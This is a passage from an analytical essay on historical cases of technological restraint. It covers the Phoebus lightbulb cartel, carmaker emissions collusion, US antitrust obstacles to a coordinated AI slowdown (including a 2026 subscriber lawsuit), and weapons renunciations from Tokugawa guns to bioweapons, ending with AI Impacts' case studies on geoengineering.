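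*The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (Krajewski, 2014) describes how Phoebus enforced the limit. Factories regularly sent samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland, and the cartel fined members whose bulbs lasted much more or less than 1,000 hours. The average life of the bulbs it tested fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34. Some members cheated by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than their customers used, so the bulbs lasted longer. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained that this was hurting everyone's sales after the effort they had all made to get away from long-lived bulbs.

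The makers argued that long-lived bulbs waste electricity. A filament that runs cooler lasts longer, but it turns less of its power into light. As a rule of thumb, running a bulb at 5% below its intended voltage roughly doubles its life and lowers its efficiency by about 9%. A 60-watt bulb uses 60 kilowatt-hours in 1,000 hours, which at 10 cents each costs $6. Getting the same light from the longer-lived design would cost nearly 60 cents more. If a bulb costs 50 cents, doubling its life saves 25 cents over those 1,000 hours, so the customer is better off with the shorter-lived bulb.

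Britain's Monopolies Commission accepted this defence in 1951. Engineers and standards officials told it that 1,000 hours was the best available compromise, and it dismissed the allegation that the cartel had shortened bulbs' lives to sell more of them.

The defence shows that 1,000 hours was a reasonable choice, but it doesn't fully explain why companies had to fine each other for choosing a different lifespan. Perhaps customers could see how long a bulb lasted but not how much electricity it wasted, so competing makers would all have made bulbs that lasted too long. But Philips complained about sales, not customers' electricity bills. Probably the cartel wanted to sell more bulbs, and its standard also happened to suit many customers.

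Phoebus lasted about 15 years, until the Second World War broke it up. Regular testing and known fines probably helped it last, though they did not stop all cheating. The cartel shows that companies can keep holding back together when it is profitable, which is the main reason competition law treats such agreements with suspicion.

### Carmakers that agreed not to be cleaner

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. They shared patents and, according to the government, agreed that none would install a new device before the others.

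One episode in the government's complaint suggests that competition might have brought exhaust controls sooner. The complaint alleged that in early 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California they could not fit the controls before the 1967 model year. That June, California approved four devices made by outside suppliers, so the law would require controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could have their own equipment ready for 1966.

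The two sides settled that autumn. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they promised not to restrict each other's work on pollution controls and to license the shared patents to anyone for free. They had always said that pooling their research sped it up. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether that was true, and the government's evidence stayed mostly secret.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, got further with a similar case. On 8 July 2021 it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had illegally restricted competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. The cleaning systems inject a fluid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. More fluid cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings between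 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, and exchanged information about how much fluid their cars would use. Each could therefore be confident that no rival would clean its exhaust much better than the law required.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted taking part. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the offence was new.

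The companies had not agreed to break the emissions limits. But the limits were only a minimum standard, and EU law protects competition to exceed it because such competition makes products better than regulators thought to demand. The treaty that forbids cartels specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. The Commission did accept some of the companies' cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add AdBlue.

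In 1999 the European Commission also approved an agreement among the makers of most washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted both the savings on customers' electricity bills and the benefit to the environment. The washing machine makers had agreed on a minimum standard and could still compete to exceed it, whereas the diesel makers had agreed not to exceed one. The same distinction could apply to AI companies. An agreement to test each new model for at least 60 days would let more careful companies test for longer, but an agreement that nobody would test for longer than 60 days would resemble the diesel case.

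### What American law makes of safety as a reason

Unlike in either car case, companies that agreed to slow AI would be giving up capability to gain safety. American law gives that purpose surprisingly little weight. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or not to make certain products, as illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

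In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe (2021), a lawyer who works on AI policy, examined whether AI developers could agree not to build unsafe systems. He identified a 1978 Supreme Court case as the main obstacle. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would tempt engineers to do poor work and that people might get hurt. The Court called restricting competition on such grounds "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law. O'Keefe noted that the engineers' argument closely resembles arguments for preventing an AI race, such as the one in "Racing to the Precipice".

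O'Keefe did find one way such an agreement might be legal. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to ethical codes in professions such as medicine and engineering, when the same conduct by ordinary companies might have been illegal per se. A code has the best chance if a professional body issues it, if it does not directly affect prices or output, and if it corrects a market failure. In a 1999 case, the failure was that patients could not easily judge dentists' advertisements. AI engineers likewise know more than their customers about whether a system is safe, so their profession could perhaps forbid them to build unsafe ones, much as doctors' codes forbid unscientific treatments.

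The engineers' society has already set something close to a precedent by advising that a computer engineer may not write software that would understate the pollution from power plants. The 1978 case was the only antitrust suit against an engineering code that O'Keefe knew of. But he claimed only that there was a respectable argument for using the rule of reason, and did not predict that an AI code would survive it.

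Companies that agreed to slow down would find this route much harder to use. A rule against building unsafe AI concerns a defect in the product, while a shared timetable controls how quickly every product improves, including safe ones. Engineers also have little to gain financially from a rule against unsafe AI, whereas a company that is falling behind clearly benefits if its rivals slow down. O'Keefe raised a further problem for both plans. Under the dental case, the benefits have to go to customers, and protecting the public from dangerous AI does not count as correcting the right market failure. The legal argument for AI restraint may therefore have to leave out the benefits to the people it is most meant to protect.

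### Buist v. Anthropic

The question reached a court in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least enable them. He wrote that it would not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.

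On 18 September four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages, the standard award in American antitrust cases, and an order ending the alleged agreement.

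*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' supportive replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply shows they meant to go ahead anyway. If a court agreed, executives would create evidence against themselves by asking whether a safety agreement is lawful.

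The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press), and they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They cite a July 2026 letter in which AI company employees gave the competitive pressure not to slow down alone as a reason for government action. The plaintiffs present that pressure as an early sign of collusion.

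The suit has weaknesses. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to present facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Four executives who publicly support the same idea may only share an opinion. The plaintiffs would also have to show that something slowed down and that this harmed subscribers. Companies generally have a right to lobby the government together, even for laws that would limit competition. The weeks of private work between three of the companies look more dangerous for them than the public statements. If they agreed on timetables during that work, the plaintiffs might find proof once the court let them demand documents. No ruling on these questions had been reported by early December 2026.

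### Exemption, guidance or neither

The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for the companies' request. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He was giving a personal opinion, and he thought the companies wanted barriers to keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Some opponents of corporate power are just as hostile. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao,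 2026) called the request "a ruse".

Congress has been somewhat more open to the idea. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. The most common answer was that it needs no exemption, but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That is a fair description of much that cartels have tried, though not of what the Commission feared in the cases of washing machines and AdBlue filler openings. Another expert thought the AI companies had already shown that their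 incentives do not favour safety, and wanted regulation instead of self-restraint.

The experts disagreed about whether existing law can handle the problem. Several trusted the rule of reason to separate real safety work from collusion. One objected that this would require agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against safety, which the 1978 engineers' case arguably forbids. A court that accepted this objection could recognise that a slowdown would prevent a disaster and still have no legal basis for allowing it. The Chamber published the answers without names or counts, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how the profession is divided.

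Guidance is currently scarce. In its last weeks, the previous administration withdrew the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this and asked for new guidelines that cover AI safety. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

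Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of an antitrust investigation could deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thought that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But much of this discussion concerns testing and sharing information, which are easier to defend than an agreement to delay products.

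A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this, but such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. Only Congress can give full protection, and it has provided a limited form in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act gives companies a defence against both private and government antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. To use the Act for a slowdown, the AI companies would need the support of an administration that has described their request as moat-digging.

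## Weapons that governments gave up or never built

Governments can agree to hold back without breaking antitrust law, but no court can make them keep the agreement. Restraint should be rarest in weapons, because a government that misjudges its rivals may lose a war, where a carmaker would lose sales. Since no law stands above governments, this section counts their restraint as voluntary, even under heavy pressure from allies, unless another state imposed it by force.

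### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up a weapon, that Japan gave up guns, is mostly wrong. Japanese smiths began copying European matchlock guns in the 1540s, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of Japan's forces. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who came to power in 1603 after a long period of civil war, closed most of the country to foreigners. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword and used almost no guns for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin offered Japan's experiment as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

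Historians who have worked in the Japanese archives reject his account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. Villagers on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation nationwide. Farmers used them to scare boar and deer away from crops, and warriors turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own scrolls.

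The shoguns controlled guns without abolishing them. They licensed guns in villages, restricted who could make and sell them, and paid one town's gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that the gunsmiths would not look for unauthorised buyers. Production fell steeply after the mid-seventeenth century. The flintlock, a newer type of gun known in Japan by 1643, never spread there.

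Guns were feasible and had recently been decisive, but the shoguns were mainly limiting what other people in Japan could do with them. They gave up little by doing this while the country was at peace and no foreign power threatened it. When American and European warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan had to rearm in a hurry. So the case can't show whether a country would hold back from a weapon that its enemies were improving.

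Japan does offer a smaller example of restraint in how people used guns. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other. Villagers who rose up against their lords sometimes brought guns but fired them only as signals. Each side would have noticed a breach immediately, and both expected to go on living alongside each other.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", as fast as possible. It would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in a form of hydrogen and might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

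The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Yet all eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the bomb, because they saw no special use for it except destroying vast areas and the people in them. The other two, Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

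The committee had considered that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. The majority argued that an American one would not deter them from trying, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to respond to an attack. The same report recommended studying how to produce more nuclear explosive and putting more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the majority was not asking the country to disarm.

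The five commissioners were divided when their chairman, Lilienthal, sent their views to President Truman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three opposed building the bomb at that time. One of them, Henry Smyth, pointed out that it would be easier to reverse a decision to wait than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean disagreed and wanted to approach Moscow in secret first, then build the bomb if that failed. He wrote that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

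On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The proposal for restraint, then three months old, never became policy. In November 1952, the United States tested a device of about 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of TNT.

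#### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet archives have since shown that Dean was right to expect competition. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the physicist German Goncharov, describes how the government ordered scientists in June 1948 to investigate a hydrogen bomb, after the spy Klaus Fuchs had handed over American plans. By that autumn Andrei Sakharov had thought of his own design, the "Layer Cake", which alternated layers of uranium and hydrogen fuel. In June 1949, before either country's leaders had made a final commitment, Soviet scientists adopted a research plan for the next year and a half.

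But Lavrenti Beria, who supervised the programme, made no new administrative decisions about it until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and on 26 February the government ordered a one-megaton bomb (Goncharov, *The Race Accelerates*). The timing strongly suggests that the announcement accelerated the Soviet programme, though it doesn't show that the programme would have stopped if the Americans had said nothing.

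Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway and tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it really did, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. The United States would by then have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, so the Soviet test would not have put it behind. The United States would then have started its own crash programme and tested a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. The Soviet Union actually tested one in November 1955, so in York's worst plausible case the two countries would have finished at about the same time. York thought it more likely that the Soviet scientists, without American tests to show that a better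 design existed, would have taken until 1957 or 1958, or even longer.

Goncharov's history supports part of York's argument. Soviet physicists had little confidence in their plans for a larger bomb until a huge American test in March 1954 convinced them that an effective design existed, and they found its principle within weeks. But York probably underestimated how far they had got on their own. Sakharov had written down the basic idea of a two-stage bomb in January 1949, and others had returned to it before the first big American test.

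York also assumes that the largest fission bombs were a good enough substitute for the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists considered the same substitute in July 1950 and decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, whose power had no obvious limit. American restraint might therefore have been fairly safe, as York argued, and still have failed to prevent the hydrogen bomb from being developed. York himself thought restraint had much less than an even chance of preventing it.

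### The test moratorium

The next attempt concerned nuclear testing. Explosions in the open air spread radioactive dust around the world, and by the late 1950s many people, including Sakharov, wanted them to end. The American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes his estimate that the radioactive carbon from even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years.

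The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after it had finished a series of tests and just before the Americans were due to start one. The Americans and the British carried on, and the Soviet Union soon resumed. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect all but small explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, after which all three countries stopped.

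Both sides had strong reasons to continue testing, since they were developing new warheads and each suspected the other of preparing in secret. The pause delayed designs and left laboratory staff with less to do. American scientists continued some of their work through about 35 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of ordinary explosive. Their government decided that these did not count as tests.

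The arrangement was always loose. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Talks stalled over inspections because monitoring equipment had trouble distinguishing small underground explosions from earthquakes.

The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing. The next day it began a series of more than 50 tests, ending a moratorium that had lasted two years and ten months. One of the tests, at about 50 megatons, was the largest explosion people have ever made.

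The world knew about the first Soviet test within days. But the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for months, while the United States had let much of its readiness to test lapse. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet one, but did not test in the air again until April 1962. Quick detection should make a moratorium easier to keep, but the party that breaks it can still gain a lead while its rival prepares to restart.

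After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a nuclear test ban. They could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory, so they left out underground tests, which could not be verified without inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The three countries have kept to it for 63 years. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

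The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. The Americans and the Soviets each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. Both had given up atmospheric testing, the most harmful kind, but underground testing was an adequate substitute.

### Biological weapons

Joy cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as his precedent for relinquishment. The US military had good evidence that the weapons worked. In trials in the Pacific in the mid-1960s, aircraft sprayed live bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and many of the monkeys became infected. When President Nixon's government reviewed the programme in 1969, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wanted to keep the ability to make the weapons.

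Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and limited further research to defence. Three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. His reasons were partly political, because the war in Vietnam had made chemical and biological weapons unpopular, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground for nerve agents in Utah. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also pressed a strategic argument on the White House. Germs were cheap, so by showing that they made good weapons, the United States would help poorer countries acquire something nearly as deadly as its own nuclear bombs. It also did not need germs to deter a germ attack, because it could threaten to respond with nuclear weapons.

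The army destroyed its stocks within about three years. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA (Central Intelligence Agency) had violated the order by keeping a few grams of shellfish toxin.

Nixon's decision made a treaty easier to reach. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreigners inspect its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value.

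The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian drug research. By the 1980s the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and was working on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected that the programme existed but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

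This is almost exactly what the repeated game predicts when one side can cheat for many years before the other finds out. But American behavior doesn't fit the game. The United States did not resume making germ weapons after Sverdlovsk, after the defection or after Yeltsin's admission. Its restraint has lasted 57 years, including two decades in which its main rival was cheating on a huge scale. Nixon had not made his decision conditional on Soviet behavior, and the United States still had the nuclear arsenal that had made the decision safe.

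Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might expose drug companies' trade secrets. Joy had predicted that kind of resistance a year earlier.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies had working lasers that could damage eyes at a distance. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one, the ZM-87, at arms fairs, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser. These weapons were silent, fairly cheap and almost impossible to guard against, since goggles block only certain colours of light.

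The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, began campaigning against blinding laser weapons in 1989. It collected evidence from eye specialists on how sudden blindness affects people, and argued that armies would be sending blind veterans home. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when it changed its policy and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. In October, a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. It was one of the first bans on a weapon that no army had yet used widely in war.

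The protocol has held for 31 years, in that no army is known to have blinded its enemies with lasers on a large scale. Governments gave up little by agreeing to it, because soldiers already had many other ways to disable an enemy, and any army that used blinding lasers would soon have faced them too. Governments also kept the lasers they valued more, since the protocol allows armies to use lasers to aim, to disable equipment and to dazzle people temporarily. The ban depends on what a weapon is designed to do, which an inspector would find hard to judge, because a strong dazzler can blind someone who stands too close.

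### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

Governments have started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on what counts as one. They have given up most of them, for very different reasons, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

| Country | How far it got | Main reasons for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Advanced research by the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, and an expectation of American help |
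| South Korea | Early programme in the 1970s | American threats to end military protection |
| Taiwan | Secret research until 1988 | American pressure, twice |
| Argentina and Brazil | Facilities to enrich uranium by the 1980s | Civilian governments and an agreement between the two |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | End of regional wars and a wish to end its isolation |
| Ukraine | Inherited Soviet warheads | Money, pressure and security assurances |
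| Libya | Imported equipment and designs | Sanctions, and fear of attack |
| Iraq | Large secret programme | Defeat in war in 1991, then inspectors |

Iraq does not count as voluntary restraint, because other countries dismantled its programme after a war. Libya is a borderline case, because it gave up its equipment in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq.

South Korea chose to end its nuclear weapons programme, but under American pressure. Its president, Park Chung-hee, started the programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops, and abandoned it when American officials made clear that pursuing a bomb would end the alliance, whose protection was South Korea's substitute for one. Taiwan faced much the same choice. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons, and it relied on American ones. Such arrangements limit how many countries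 have nuclear weapons by persuading other countries to depend on one that keeps them.

Sweden had no formal alliance, and its supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons in 1954. Its scientists thought they could build them within about ten years. The governing party was divided, so it put off the decision while research continued. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, its officers had come to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional forces, and they privately expected the United States to help Sweden in a war with the Soviet Union.

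South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after taking office in 1989 and made this public in 1993. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so the threat that had justified the bombs was fading. Some observers suspect that his government also did not want to hand the weapons to the Black majority government it expected to follow.

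Ukraine gave up the most weapons, with the weakest protection in return. At independence in 1991 it had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its soil, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for nuclear fuel, aid and a written promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders, which did not commit anyone to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine may not have been able to make the warheads usable or keep them safely, but other governments will probably remember that it gave them up and was later invaded.

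### Were the abandoned weapons useless?

Nearly all of these cases are consistent with Barnett and colleagues' view that nobody can prevent a decisive technology, since the atomic and hydrogen bombs exist even though some countries renounced them. But the cases do count against the stronger belief that every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so. Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons decades ago but have not.

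Some of the weapons that governments gave up or never built had seemed useful to military leaders. American generals wanted to keep biological weapons after seeing them work, and the Soviet government thought them worth the labour of tens of thousands of people. Sweden's commander asked for the atomic bomb years before his successors decided they could do without it. These cases weaken the common argument that governments gave up only weapons that were not much use. Nixon's advisers did say this about biological weapons, and armies could say it about blinding lasers, but people often make this judgement in hindsight, when a weapon's absence makes it look as if nobody wanted it.

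The reply is more convincing if "not much use" means not much use to a country that already had something better. Nuclear weapons made it easy for the United States to give up biological weapons, and American protection made it easier for South Korea to give up nuclear weapons. This fits the determinists' narrower test, which exempts technologies that have a close substitute. But governments can disagree about what counts as a close substitute. Oppenheimer's committee thought that atomic bombs made the hydrogen bomb unnecessary, while the Soviet scientists who considered a very large atomic bomb thought that the hydrogen bomb was still needed.

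Argentina and Brazil come closest to being an exception to the test. They were long-standing rivals, neither had an ally pledged to defend it with nuclear weapons, and a bomb would have given either country a great advantage over the other. Both had secret nuclear programmes under military rule. In the 1980s their leaders began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency that still inspects both. Neither has built a bomb. But it is less clear that either government expected to need one, since the two had not fought each other since the 1850s and historians still dispute how seriously Argentina wanted one.

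## What lists of cases and statistical studies show

Famous cases such as Kawasaki's slower motorcycle and Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons show that restraint is possible, but they don't show how common it is. A few researchers have tried to collect cases more systematically, and others have compared companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that didn't.

### Maas's 160 candidates

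Matthijs Maas compiled one of the longest lists while working on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It held about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, decided against it or abandoned it after developing it. The decision could be unilateral, coordinated or imposed from outside. Maas subjectively rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case might transfer to advanced AI. He called the list preliminary and said many cases needed much more analysis.

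Maas sorted the delays by cause. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries thread across a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Infighting among officials delayed the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles. Maas also listed technologies that people had considered and dropped, such as radioactive "death dust" and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

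The candidates for restraint are the technologies that people dropped, since an inventor who overlooks an idea, such as the flying shuttle, isn't holding back. Many of the dropped technologies probably failed for ordinary reasons. Cost helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. In the 1960s the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

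Maas's account of electric cars is especially doubtful. They sold about as well as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, and he attributed their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the energy that a battery of a given size can store rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so early batteries were probably too weak. Companies might have improved batteries sooner if buyers had cared more about clean air, but nobody was giving up electric cars to prevent harm.

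The list also repeats the story that the Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, which historians of Japan reject. It has 160 cases from many fields, too many for one researcher to check each against archival records.

Maas acknowledged much of this. He wrote that in some cases people thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others the cause was political instability or a quarrel between institutions. He found real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases".

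Maas mainly argued that any list leaves out cases of restraint. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but histories mention weapons that nobody built only briefly, if at all. When a record does survive, later readers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that its developers would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas concluded that historians probably underestimate how often people hold back. That is plausible, but nobody can tell by how much without the missing records.

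### Three temptations with a price

AI Impacts includes only cases that involved concern about harm to others, so its list is much shorter. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger published three case studies in March 2023, each titled *Resisted Technological Temptation*, and estimated what people gave up in each case.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Opposition to research |
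| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, or more, in some countries | Politics and regulation |
| Deliberate-infection trials of Covid-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more | Ethical review |

#### Geoengineering

The geoengineering study is about cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger put the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. He also judged the risks, such as shifts in rainfall, to be much smaller than those of continued warming. He acknowledged that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering. If they are right about the risks, governments have given up much less than he estimated.

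Until 2006 there was a taboo on even writing about solar geoengineering, and scientists published one or two papers a year. That year Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained much harder. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small plume of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) write in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that it would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind.

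SCoPEx never released any particles. The researchers told their advisory committee in late 2023 that they intended to suspend the project (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024), and Harvard announced its end in March 2024. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the failure to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Later in 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped another experiment, which sprayed sea-salt mist to reflect sunlight (Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?*, 2024). The scientists had wanted to continue in both cases, so neither is an example of scientists restraining themselves.

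Start-ups have been harder to stop. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American company, released balloons in Mexico without asking permission. They contained sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. The company sells "cooling credits" to pay for more flights. Stardust, which is better funded, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles and a way to spread them, and said it would deploy them only for governments. Disapproval can stop a university scientist who needs grants and a committee's support more easily than it can stop a company with private investors.

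#### Nuclear power

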